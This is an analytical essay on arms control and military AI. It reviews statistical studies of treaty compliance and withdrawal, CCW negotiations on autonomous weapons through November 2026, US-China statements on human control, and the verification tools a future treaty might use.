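Military AI could also stop a doubtful state from agreeing to a treaty. If inspections would expose so much about the state's forces that the harm to it rose from 1 to 3, the value of inspections in the 50 per cent row would fall from 1.5 to −0.5. The state would then keep racing, and a hopeful change of leader in Beijing or Washington would produce no treaty. Any agreement would need a 58 per cent chance of compliance to be worthwhile, and at that level it would include only light monitoring.

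### What military AI shares with the lasting treaties

The weapons that great powers have given up for good were mostly ones they could do without. But armies expect to use autonomous drones and targeting software every day against every kind of enemy, so these are more like the missiles and mines whose limits failed. An AI system that could launch nuclear weapons by itself is much closer to a warhead in orbit, since it would add little to a force that can already retaliate and would frighten its owner almost as much as its enemy.

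The lasting bans also apply the same rule to everyone. No country has to accept a ratio, as Japan did, or a ceiling that becomes unfair as the balance of power shifts. A rule that humans must decide on nuclear use would share this advantage, but a cap on computing power or the number of drones would lead to arguments over each country's share. Membership also matters. Nearly every state with a chemical industry belongs to the chemical weapons ban, but China stayed outside the INF Treaty and Russia outside the landmine convention. An AI treaty between Washington and Beijing alone would leave out Russia, and any country that could copy a trained model might become another rival outside the treaty.

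Military AI differs most from nuclear testing, where a sizeable violation causes detectable tremors. Software is more like a laboratory that openly makes vaccines and secretly makes weapons. Members would therefore probably stay in a ban on automated nuclear launch, because they would have little reason to leave, but it might take a defector to reveal a violation.

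## What statistical studies show about treaties and withdrawal

A treaty can have an excellent record simply because the states that joined it had little reason to break it. States choose which treaties to join, and whatever leads them to join may also explain why they comply. Social scientists call this a selection problem. A historian of one country can look for evidence of what its leaders wanted, but researchers who compare hundreds of countries or thousands of treaties have to estimate it, and their conclusions depend heavily on how good those estimates are.

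### Why members can look better behaved than they are

Suppose 100 states must decide whether to join a treaty banning a weapon. Eighty have no interest in the weapon and 20 are tempted by it. Forty per cent of the tempted states will try to build it whether or not they join, so the treaty has no effect.

| | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| States with no interest in the weapon | 76 | 4 |
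| Tempted states | 5 | 15 |
| States that try to build it | 2 | 6 |
| Share that try to build it | 2.5% | 32% |

Non-members are about 13 times as likely to try to build the weapon, even though the treaty has no effect. The difference disappears if researchers compare only the tempted states, because 40% of each group try (two of the five members and six of the 15 non-members). In practice, it is hard to know which states are tempted.

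In *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, Fuhrmann and Li found evidence of this kind of sorting among the 109 states eligible to join treaties that ban nuclear weapons from a region. States involved in military conflicts, or with resources useful for a nuclear programme, were less likely to ratify. But states that expected to come into conflict with a nuclear power were more likely to ratify, so the states that join are not always those with the fewest security concerns.

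The NPT's members also had different motives for joining, according to *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an essay from CSIS, a research institute in Washington. Some never wanted a bomb, while others did but joined because of pressure from allies or the promise of civilian nuclear technology. In a few countries, new leaders may have regretted their predecessors' decision to join. All of these countries have good reason to claim that they never wanted a bomb.

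A treaty can be useful for screening states even when it doesn't change their behaviour. Peh and Park, in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, argue that people who cite North Korea as proof of the NPT's failure overlook the treaty's role in screening states and detecting violations. Screening would work less well for military AI, because even compliant governments have a reason to refuse inspections that could compromise their security.

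### Fuhrmann and Lupu's study of the NPT

In 2016 Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu summarised 13 quantitative studies of the NPT and the spread of nuclear weapons. Six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

Their own study covers 1970 to 2000, with each country in each year as a separate observation. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the NPT, then paired members with non-members that had looked about equally likely to join. They inferred each government's preferences from the other treaties it had joined, using a technique from Lupu's earlier work.

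Among the paired countries, non-members had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, while members had a 1.14 per cent chance. If the pairs are comparable, membership reduced the chance by more than four-fifths.

CSIS calls Fuhrmann and Lupu's study the most credible statistical answer so far, but doubts that anyone can fully separate the treaty's effect from the reasons states joined. Researchers can't assign membership at random, so Fuhrmann and Lupu matched countries on the characteristics they could measure, and a government that wants a bomb will try to hide the signs. But they found that a hidden influence would have to be quite large to reverse their result.

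As an invented example, suppose the treaty had no effect, governments that secretly wanted a bomb pursued one in 10 per cent of years, and other governments did so in 0.5 per cent. About 65 per cent of non-members, but only 7 per cent of members, would have to secretly want a bomb to produce the two rates that Fuhrmann and Lupu found. A gap that wide between countries with similar measured characteristics seems unlikely, but it is possible because India, Israel and Pakistan made up a growing share of non-members as other countries joined.

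The data are also limited. Few countries have ever tried to build a nuclear bomb, and governments keep the dates of their programmes secret, so reclassifying a handful of cases can change the result. If a member had a programme that nobody discovered, the researchers would have counted it as compliant, which makes the treaty look more effective than it was. However, countries that export nuclear technology also restricted sales to states outside the NPT, so the system built around the treaty probably held back some non-members too, which makes the treaty look less effective than it was. The treaty very likely restrained some of its members, but a reduction of four-fifths is probably too high an estimate.

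### How often states leave treaties and organisations

Withdrawals are easier to count than the motives for them, but researchers still get different totals. Helfer compiled withdrawals from multilateral treaties (those with more than two parties) between 1945 and 2004. Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* used the UN's treaty register for 1945 to 2010.

| Count | Ratifications | Withdrawals | Withdrawals per 100 ratifications |
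|---|---|---|---|
| Helfer, all withdrawals | 32,021 | 1,547 | 4.8 |
| Schmidt, all withdrawals | 74,255 | 1,430 | 1.9 |
| Schmidt, one state leaving while others stay | 74,255 | 572 | 0.8 |

The highest of these figures is six times the lowest, and none is an annual rate, so a claim that states "rarely" leave treaties means little without a stated counting method. Schmidt's narrowest count excludes coordinated withdrawals, such as the end of the Warsaw Pact in 1991.

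Withdrawals held steady or declined slightly relative to ratifications over the period Helfer studied. Of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, only 191, or 3.5 per cent, had lost a member. Helfer infers that a few treaties turn out badly for many of their members, which then leave in groups. Older treaties have had more time to lose members, and of the 265 from 1945 to 1949, 37, or 14 per cent, had lost at least one.

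Security treaties appear to lose members less often than other kinds. Schmidt identified 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave a treaty that still bound the others, and only nine involved security treaties. That is about one such exit for every 27 security treaties in the data, compared with one for every 12 treaties overall and one for every five human rights treaties. Sceptics would expect the opposite, since they think states abandon promises most readily when their safety is at stake.

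But the data leave out the exits that sceptics usually cite. They don't cover Japan's exit from the naval limits, which came before 1945, or the American and Russian withdrawals from the INF, Open Skies and CFE treaties, which all came after 2010. Both researchers also exclude treaties between two countries, such as the ABM Treaty. Helfer also excluded notices that states took back before they took effect, and neither count includes states that stopped complying without giving notice.

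States have also withdrawn about 200 times since 1945 from a set of 493 intergovernmental organisations. They were more likely to leave when their preferences diverged from those of other members, or when another state had already left. The level of democracy in the country and the organisation was also linked to withdrawal, though less strongly. Nationalism does not explain most of these withdrawals.

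This contagion would be especially dangerous for a treaty with few members. If China, Russia and the United States agreed to limit military AI, the departure of any one of them would remove much of the others' reason to stay, so the treaty's survival would depend on the member most inclined to leave. A treaty with many members can more easily survive the loss of a minor one. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, point out that North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT did not set off a rush to build nuclear weapons.

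### What a state loses by leaving

Leaving a treaty can damage a state's relations with the members that remain. To measure the damage, Schmidt counted other states' ratifications of treaties that the departing state already belonged to, in the years before and after each of the 222 first exits. He then compared the change among members of the abandoned treaty with the change among non-members. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a worldwide slowdown in treaty-making.

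Schmidt illustrates the calculation with a small example. Two members of a treaty together ratify three other agreements with a state before that state leaves the treaty and one afterwards, so their average falls from 1.5 to 0.5. Four non-members together ratify four agreements with it before the exit and two afterwards, so their average falls from 1 to 0.5. The members' average fell by 0.5 more than the non-members', so the estimated effect of the exit is a loss of half an agreement per member.

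Schmidt matched each remaining member of a treaty with non-members that had a similar record of cooperation and trade with the state that left, and similar levels of power and democracy. Over the seven years from the exit, members ratified 7.9 per cent fewer agreements with the departing state than the comparison predicted. For an average treaty, which has about 25 members, that is about 29 fewer ratifications than the expected 368, or slightly more than one per member.

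Relations might already have been worsening before the state left. To check, Schmidt repeated the analysis as if each exit had happened two years earlier, and found no significant drop. Relations with non-members did not worsen after the real exits. He concludes that a state that leaves a treaty mainly damages its relations with the partners it left, and does not acquire a general reputation for unreliability. This makes it less likely that fear for its reputation will keep a great power in an AI treaty, unless the countries whose cooperation it needs are also members.

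France's partial withdrawal from NATO in 1966 shows how this can happen. President Charles de Gaulle told the United States that its troops must leave France. For several years afterward, NATO members ratified fewer agreements with France. Meanwhile, the Soviet ambassador said his country would gladly sign an alliance or non-aggression treaty with France. By 1972, two years after de Gaulle's death, cooperation had returned to its earlier level. This recovery was unusually complete. In the data as a whole, cooperation was still below its previous level ten years after an exit.

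Schmidt found that withdrawal did more damage when a major power left or when the treaty had many members. Exits from security and economic treaties also reduced cooperation on other subjects. However, Schmidt analysed these two kinds of treaty together, and 121 of the exits were from economic treaties and nine were from security treaties. The result is therefore weak evidence about arms control in particular.

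Even if the full effect applied to arms control, it would probably not deter a government from leaving a treaty if it expected a lasting military advantage. Losing about one ratification per partner over seven years is a small loss compared with such an advantage, although some lost agreements might matter much more than others. These losses could affect the decision when a state would gain little by leaving. The United States, for example, gained little by leaving the Open Skies Treaty.

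Negotiators could increase the penalty for leaving by recruiting more members. At Schmidt's average rate, a state would lose about two ratifications by leaving a three-member AI treaty and about 170 by leaving one with 150 members. But a higher penalty might also encourage a government to stay and cheat instead of leaving openly.

### Which arms agreements succeed

*Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* (Lippert, 2024) compares 22 arms agreements between rivals since the end of the First World War. It uses qualitative comparative analysis, which records whether each case has certain features and looks for combinations that consistently go with success or failure. The features are great-power rivalry, limits on a country's total forces, demilitarised areas, and delegation, which means giving an international organisation or other body a role in carrying out the agreement.

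Agreements tended to fail when they limited the total forces of rival great powers, or when great powers were rivals and had delegated nothing to an outside body. Lippert suggests several reasons. No agreement can cover every military capability, so states move money into whatever it leaves out. Fixed limits are also hard to adapt when alliances change, as happened with the CFE Treaty after the Warsaw Pact dissolved.

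A treaty that capped Chinese and American military AI without creating an inspectorate would have both combinations of features that Lippert associates with failure. His evidence is limited, however, because four features can combine in 16 ways, which leaves fewer than two cases per combination on average. The selection problem also applies, because rivals may delegate inspections only when they already want an agreement to work. Adding an inspectorate would therefore not necessarily save a treaty that neither side wanted.

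In a later study, *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe*, Lippert (2025) considered when a stronger state will give up some of its lead. Only seven of 29 agreements changed the balance between the parties. Lippert's theory is that the stronger side will accept a relative loss if it can't easily afford to maintain its lead, considers the region fairly safe and thinks the existing military balance is unstable. The theory correctly predicted the outcome in 23 cases.

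This is good support for the sceptics' claim that great powers don't bargain away an advantage, though it doesn't show that they refuse all limits. Most of the agreements preserved the existing balance, and a treaty that did the same for military AI might still slow a race. But the two sides would have to agree on what the balance was, and they can't count each other's software.

Egel and Vaynman draw more hopeful lessons from a wider range of agreements. They note that states have signed arms treaties when relations were good and when they were tense. Cheating didn't always end cooperation. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the INF Treaty while Soviet violations of earlier agreements remained unresolved. A treaty can also stay useful after a violation. The United States had doubted Russia's compliance with Open Skies since at least 2010, but the treaty's flights still gave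 it important information about Russian activity in Ukraine in 2014.

These examples show that arms control doesn't require good relations or perfect compliance. Egel and Vaynman chose the cases to make an argument and did not count successes and failures, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often agreements survive cheating.

### Hawks, doves and the American Senate

American treaty decisions depend heavily on domestic politics, partly because two-thirds of the senators present must approve a treaty. Of 24 American decisions on arms control treaties between 1963 and 2021, 15 supported an agreement and nine rejected or abandoned one. A qualitative comparative analysis of these decisions points to two main routes to rejection or withdrawal.

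Under Democratic presidents, treaties failed when they seemed to bind the United States more than its rivals, as when the Senate rejected the nuclear test ban in 1999. Under Republican presidents, the United States rejected or left treaties when conservative sceptics were also strong in the Senate, as with its withdrawal from the INF and Open Skies treaties.

These combinations, together with similar patterns for the decisions in favour of treaties, account for 21 of the 24 cases. One exception is the withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, which happened under the same recorded conditions as two agreements that the United States joined. The data also omit the years in which a president could have left a treaty but stayed, so they can't show how likely a withdrawal is under a Republican president with a sceptical Senate.

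Republican presidents have an advantage in getting security treaties through the Senate. In the 33 votes held on such treaties between 1948 and 2020, the share of senators voting against was significantly higher under Democratic presidents. *Hawks, Doves, and Arms Control* (2018) offers an explanation. A senator who can't judge the details of a treaty may assume that a hawk would sign only a good one, while a dove might sign a bad one. A dovish president can overcome these doubts by winning over well-informed senators, but has to offer them something in return. This concession, which the paper calls a "ratification premium", is usually more military effort in areas the treaty doesn't cover.

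To win support for New START, Barack Obama increased planned spending on modernising the nuclear arsenal to $85 billion. Thirteen Republican senators voted for the treaty and 26 voted against it.

A president might win votes for a ban on automated nuclear launch by promising to buy more autonomous drones. Both sides could then comply with the ban while competing harder in everything else. A hawkish president might not need that promise, but Republican presidents made every American withdrawal among the 24 decisions. The presidents best placed to get an AI treaty through the Senate may therefore belong to the party whose later presidents are most likely to withdraw from it.

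### Applying these averages to military AI

The NPT result is the strongest evidence here that a treaty can restrain its members, but it doesn't show whether the five recognised nuclear powers would have accepted similar limits. Membership also came with inspections, and sometimes with pressure from powerful allies. Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate combines the effects of both with the effect of promising not to acquire nuclear weapons, so an AI treaty that contained only a promise might achieve much less.

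CSIS hopes that a better understanding of how the NPT works could help negotiators design treaties on autonomous weapons. The most transferable lesson is probably about middle powers. Countries that depend on allies or foreign technology might accept limits on military AI for the same reasons they accepted the NPT, if others could detect violations, but China and the United States depend much less on others.

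The withdrawal data are even further removed from a contest between great powers. Most of the exits Schmidt studied were from economic treaties, and his data end in 2010. Chatham House (2026) describes withdrawals from and violations of a wide range of arms treaties over the last 20 years, many of which happened too late to be included in Schmidt's or Helfer's counts.

Chatham House says Cold War agreements played a crucial part in preventing arms races. The studies of withdrawal can't test that claim, because they record which treaties states joined and left, not how many weapons those states built. Future data on military AI may not settle the question either. Only a few countries are likely to lead in the technology, and they may all join the same treaty or all stay out, so researchers would be unable to compare members with similar non-members.

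## Negotiations on military AI up to December 2026

No treaty limits military AI yet, so there is no record of states breaking or leaving one. But governments have discussed the subject since 2014, and their proposals, votes and refusals are some evidence of which limits they would accept. By December 2026, a large majority of governments supported binding rules on autonomous weapons, while the United States and Russia opposed them. The texts that both the United States and China had accepted contained no way to check compliance.

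### The talks in Geneva from 2014 to September 2026

CCW members first met to discuss autonomous weapons in May 2014. After three years of informal meetings, they created a group of government experts, which began work in November 2017. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. Governments gave up little by accepting these two principles, because the law already bound them.

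A review conference in December 2021 failed to agree to negotiate a treaty. In March 2022, Russia refused to adopt the agenda for the experts' next session, so they met informally. In 2023 the CCW's members told the experts to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument by 2026, without deciding whether it would be binding. That year the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the Red Cross asked governments to conclude a treaty by 2026.

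In September 2025, 42 states declared the expert group's draft good enough to start negotiating from. A year later the group adopted its report by consensus, including the loose definition of an autonomous weapon. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, considers the report heavily watered down and blames both countries. He supports a treaty, but his account of the talks is the most detailed available.

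### What each side wanted in November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. The convention has 128 members, and under its consensus rule any one of them can block a decision. Russia used this power on the first day to hold up the agenda, as it had in 2022.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol, according to the legal news site Jurist. The main proposal was to negotiate one by 2028, though about a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. Most governments at the conference held that the laws of war were not designed for machines that make targeting decisions.

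The United States preferred voluntary norms. A Pentagon directive already requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A voluntary international norm would let the United States keep that standard and later change it without other countries' agreement.

Russia argued that existing law already governs autonomous weapons. It also cited a paper it had submitted in 2024, in which it said the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests and stay within the consensus framework. If Russia is right about the law, a protocol that restated it should burden Russia very little. Its resistance even to such a protocol suggests it also worried about what a protocol might add to existing law.

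Since 2018 China has said that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. In a 2022 paper it described autonomous weapons as unacceptable only if they have all five of these features: they are lethal, operate without human involvement from start to finish, cannot be stopped once activated, kill indiscriminately, and can expand their own capabilities by learning. Few armies would want a weapon they couldn't switch off, so a ban on these terms would prohibit almost nothing that anyone is likely to build.

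The Red Cross has no vote in the CCW, but governments take its views on the laws of war seriously. Since 2021 it has recommended banning autonomous weapons that are designed to target people or whose effects users can't sufficiently predict, and restricting the rest. After the conference it said it regretted that members had not agreed to "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

### How the mandate changed during the week

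The proposal for a binding protocol had majority support at the start of the week. According to Løvold, its wording changed as supporters tried to satisfy the United States and Russia.

| Time | Wording under discussion | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" | Both the task and the legal form were in dispute |
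| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would specify and codify existing law | New rules would follow only "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements | The text no longer promised a protocol |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | The instrument's legal force was left open |
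| About 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | "Negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" disappeared |

The experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, and the Swiss foreign ministry called this a "significant step forward" and said the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible.

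Calling the new mandate "significant" is partly justified but somewhat generous. The group's 2023 mandate covered only the elements of an instrument, whereas the new one covers the instrument itself. The alternative wording that appeared on Thursday, "consider and formulate", would have returned the group to its old task.

Losing the word "negotiate" probably matters less than the struggle over it suggests. In 2019 the UN General Assembly, acting on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a binding treaty. The loss of "protocol" is more serious, because the CCW's binding rules on particular weapons are in its protocols and members will have to agree by consensus to create another. A state that dislikes the draft can therefore let the drafting go ahead and then block the result in 2028.

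A CCW protocol enters into force six months after 20 states consent to it. The last two new protocols, on blinding lasers and on explosives left behind after wars, each took about three years from adoption to take effect. At that pace, a protocol on autonomous weapons would not take effect until late 2031, even if every member agreed to adopt it at the end of 2028.

### Who blocked a treaty mandate

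Reports of the conference differ on who was responsible. Løvold opens by attributing the failure to Russia's refusal to accept the word "negotiate", although his headline names both countries. Jurist also blames both. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reproduces a Swissinfo report that names the United States among the opponents of a treaty mandate.

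These accounts describe different stages of the same week. Both countries weakened the text until it no longer promised anything binding. As far as Løvold's account shows, only Russia then held out against the remaining wording. Its head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow allowing him to accept "negotiations" of any kind.

Supporters had given up on a mandate for a binding treaty by two o'clock on Saturday morning, so Russia's last objection did not defeat one. It isn't certain that the United States would have blocked a binding mandate alone if Russia had agreed to one. But Washington had said it preferred voluntary norms, and it had no need to cast an unpopular veto while Russia was willing to. The final sessions were closed to the public, so accounts of them depend partly on what delegates chose to tell people in the corridors.

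### What "98 states" means

Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, and supporters often cite its count. Jurist describes the same 98 states more cautiously, as "supporting or open to negotiating" a binding instrument. Swissinfo wrote that nearly 100 countries favoured negotiating a binding ban.

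These descriptions mean different things. A government can be open to negotiating a treaty without promising to sign it, and it can want autonomous weapons regulated but not banned. If all 98 belong to the CCW, they make up 77 per cent of its members, which is strong support for starting negotiations. It is unknown how many would accept a particular prohibition, because the conference never reached a detailed discussion of one.

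The count also gives every government the same weight. That is appropriate for judging whether a new rule has international support, but less useful for predicting an arms race, in which the few states with the most advanced programmes matter far more than the other 90.

### Votes, summits and an American declaration

States have also taken positions on military AI through processes that no single state can veto. A majority can pass a resolution in the UN General Assembly. The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), where each government decides whether to endorse the final text. In 2023, the United States opened its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy to other countries. None of these texts is legally binding.

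| Text | Date | Support | Major powers outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague | February 2023 | About 60 states, including the United States and China | Russia, which the hosts did not invite |
| American political declaration | 2023 | 58 states by late 2024 | China, Russia |
| General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons | December 2023 | 152 for, 4 against, 11 abstentions | Russia and India voted against; China abstained |
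| REAIM blueprint for action, Seoul | September 2024 | About 60 states, including the United States | China, Russia |
| General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons | December 2024 | 166 for, 3 against, 15 abstentions | Russia voted against |
| General Assembly resolution on military AI in general | December 2024 | 159 for, 2 against, 5 abstentions | Russia voted against |
| Resolution on autonomous weapons, in the Assembly's disarmament committee | November 2025 | 156 for, 5 against, 8 abstentions | The United States and Russia voted against; China abstained |
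| Resolution on AI in nuclear command, in the same committee | November 2025 | 115 for, 8 against, 44 abstentions | The United States and Russia voted against |
| REAIM text, A Coruña in Spain | February 2026 | 35 of the 85 states attending | United States, China |

Large majorities in the General Assembly voted for resolutions that called for little action. In 2023 the Assembly requested a report from the Secretary-General, and in 2024 it set up two days of consultations in New York. A government could vote for both resolutions without wanting a treaty. The United States supported the 2023 resolution and opposed the 2025 one, so its position had hardened well before the Geneva conference.

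The American declaration calls on states to test military AI thoroughly, train the people who use it and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. A careful army would probably adopt these practices for its own sake. The first version also said that humans should stay in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. The United States dropped that sentence before inviting other countries to endorse the text in November 2023.

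The first REAIM summit produced a text vague enough for both the United States and China to accept, but later summits lost support as they moved towards practical commitments. China did not endorse the Seoul blueprint, which affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Two months later, however, Xi agreed to much the same principle with the American president. China evidently had no great objection to the principle, so it may have disliked another part of the blueprint or preferred to settle the matter directly with the United States.

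The number of supporters fell from about 60 to 35 even though the text was non-binding, and its specific wording can't fully explain the drop. Some delegates in Spain said that tension between the United States and its European allies had made governments hesitant to sign anything together. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, compared governments' position to a prisoner's dilemma, since they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries.

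### What the United States and China have agreed

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made their first statement on military AI in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

The White House announced the next step, a dialogue and incident channel, after Xi's visit in September 2026. It said the next exchange of views would take place by November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that, according to the White House, the leaders also agreed to call AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for it.

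The Chinese account, as Lonergan quotes it, was less definite. It said the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI", wording that sets no date and creates no new body. It also said they can jointly prevent the misuse of AI, and that AI must stay under human control. Beijing's language changed little afterwards. Chinese state media still called the technology artificial intelligence when they reported the leaders' next meeting in November.

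That meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, while the CCW's members were arguing in Geneva. The claim that it produced an understanding on military AI comes from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who spoke on television the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing two rather different commitments. The first was that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" the technology makes, and that it should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The second was that no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved".

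The two versions would treat a drone that picks out and destroys one truck differently. Destroying the truck is a military decision but not a major operation, so the broad version would require a human to be involved, while the narrow one would let the drone act alone as long as a person had ordered the wider attack. Neither version defines involvement, so even a hurried approval would apparently satisfy both.

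The Chinese government's account is even vaguer. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's own view and mentions neither weapons nor an agreement about them. The report records an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, so the omission of military AI is probably deliberate, or else the two sides discussed it without agreeing on wording.

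AI was also not among the main points of the joint statement that Trump, Xi and Putin issued in Shenzhen the same day. The Arms Control Association lists those points as a dialogue on nuclear risks, reform of the United Nations, oil production and criticism of the International Criminal Court. More than a week later, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted in its headline that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

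Bessent's account is good evidence that the US government wants people to think an agreement exists, some evidence that the leaders discussed one, and weak evidence of what China has accepted. Because no text has been published, either government can interpret the understanding as it likes or drop it without notice.

"Human control" may also mean different things in Beijing and Washington. Lonergan points out that China considers AI a danger to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security. When Xi says that humans must control AI, he may be thinking partly of chatbots that spread forbidden opinions, while an American official could take the same words as a promise about drones.

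### How an incident channel could help

The September measures come without verification or enforcement, so Lonergan judges them only by whether they could help to prevent an accidental escalation.

Suppose an American program that defends military networks against hackers attacks a Chinese network by mistake. Washington could use the channel to tell Beijing within minutes that the program had malfunctioned and that the US had shut it down. Chinese officials couldn't verify the explanation, but they could wait to see whether the attack stopped before deciding how to respond.

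The channel would work only if both governments were willing to use it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. China and the United States held talks on nuclear arms control that November, but the Arms Control Association reports that China declined another round because it objected to American arms transfers to Taiwan. The United States broke off its dialogue with Russia on strategic stability after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Governments often suspend such contacts to show displeasure, so they tend to stop just as the danger of misunderstanding increases.

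Some experts want the United States and China to go further. In a lecture in Beijing, Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, suggested a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds, which scientists would define. According to *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* (Yang, 2026), he especially wanted the two countries to discuss it. At the same event, Zhou Bo, a retired Chinese colonel, said that they should lead in making rules instead of waiting for Europe. Geiss's moratorium would limit capabilities, which nothing the two governments have announced would do. It would also need a way to find out whether the other side had crossed a threshold, which the two governments have so far left out.

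### The White House accord and the American lead

The Trump administration and AI companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It provides for internal safety controls, an oversight team and external audits. Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, explains that the accord addresses risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats. It does not regulate autonomous weapons, and it does not legally bind the companies. Even a binding version would govern how companies develop their models rather than how armies use them.

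Mahmood also describes an argument among American policymakers that bears on whether Washington wants a treaty. By some estimates, American laboratories are six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Some policymakers want to close gaps in the chip export controls to extend that lead to as much as two years before they negotiate. China might then prefer a deal soon to a worse one later. The administration tightened those controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories had to keep their lead.

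The idea has some historical support. Mahmood argues that rivals have signed strategic arms treaties either as equals or after one of them concluded that it couldn't win. But Japan accepted an inferior ratio of battleships in 1922 and left the treaty once its navy thought it could do better. China would have the same reason to leave an AI treaty if it caught up. In the meantime, an American effort to widen the gap gives China a strong reason to speed up its own work.

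### Whether the consensus rule is the real obstacle

Supporters of a treaty attribute the failure in Geneva to the consensus rule, which gives every member a veto. They say most governments wanted to negotiate and the rule let a few prevent it. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, blamed the consensus principle for an "empty agreement". The table of wording is good evidence for this view, because each change moved the text away from what the majority had asked for and towards what Russia and the United States would tolerate.

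But states have also agreed to prohibitions under the same rule. In 1995 the CCW's members agreed by consensus to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. China, Russia and the United States all accepted the ban later. It left them free to use lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs, which mattered much more to them, so they had little reason to veto it.

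Results in other forums are also evidence against blaming the consensus rule. The United States and China did not endorse the REAIM text in Spain, even though no country could veto it. The United States and Russia voted against the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, although they couldn't block it. Abolishing the consensus rule would have given supporters a mandate in November, but it wouldn't have made either country more willing to join any resulting treaty.

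If anything, the consensus rule in Geneva makes opposition look smaller than it is. A government with doubts about a treaty can keep quiet there while Russia objects. In the General Assembly, it has to vote, abstain or be visibly absent. China abstained in 2023 and 2025, which suggests that it does not strongly want a treaty, despite its statements about banning fully autonomous weapons.

Geiss thinks a global convention is unrealistic for now, but says states broadly agree on three principles: that humanitarian law applies to AI weapons, that humans must keep control over the use of force, and that AI should be kept out of nuclear command. The first restates existing law. The second has wide support partly because governments haven't agreed on what control requires. The third has already met opposition, since the United States and Russia opposed the 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command.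 They may have objected to the resolution's details rather than the principle, but a treaty would also have to include details.

Supporters can reasonably answer that many treaties begin without the most powerful states, and some supporters now want to negotiate outside the CCW. The nuclear test ban is a discouraging precedent. In 1996 India blocked consensus on the text at the disarmament conference in Geneva, so the treaty's supporters took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. Thirty years later it is still not in force, partly because India, one of the 44 states that must ratify it first, has not done so.

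## What multilateral institutions could add to a treaty on military AI

The nuclear test ban has not taken effect after thirty years, but its monitoring organisation has operated for almost all of that time, and its sensors detected all six of North Korea's tests. An institution can keep checking compliance while governments change or lose interest, and it can give members something to lose if they cheat. Governments have built several tools like this around the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and most of these tools have some equivalent for military AI.

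| Tool | In the nuclear regime | Possible equivalent for military AI |
|---|---|---|
| Regular inspection | IAEA inspectors count nuclear material | Visits to data centres, test ranges and weapons bases |
| Shared information | States declare their material, facilities and exports | Registers of chips and large training runs, reports of accidents |
| Benefits tied to membership | Reactor technology, training and fuel | Advanced chips, rented computing power, help with testing |
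| Control of supplies | Exporters sell only to buyers that accept safeguards | Exporters of chips and chip-making machines do the same |
| Agreed penalties | Loss of assistance, then a report to the Security Council | Loss of chips and trade |
| Domestic laws and agencies | National regulators license operators and keep accounts | A regulator with power over AI companies and arms makers |

Benefits can't easily make up for slow detection. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a government with a discount factor of 0.7 kept the bargain if its rival noticed cheating after one period, but broke it if that took four. Suppose membership also brings a benefit worth b in every period, which a cheat keeps until its rival catches it. If detection takes n periods, restraint holds when

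δⁿ(4 + b) ≥ 2

If detection takes two periods, a benefit of about 0.1 is enough to keep this government complying. If it takes four, the benefit must be at least 4.3, which is more than the value of mutual restraint, 3.

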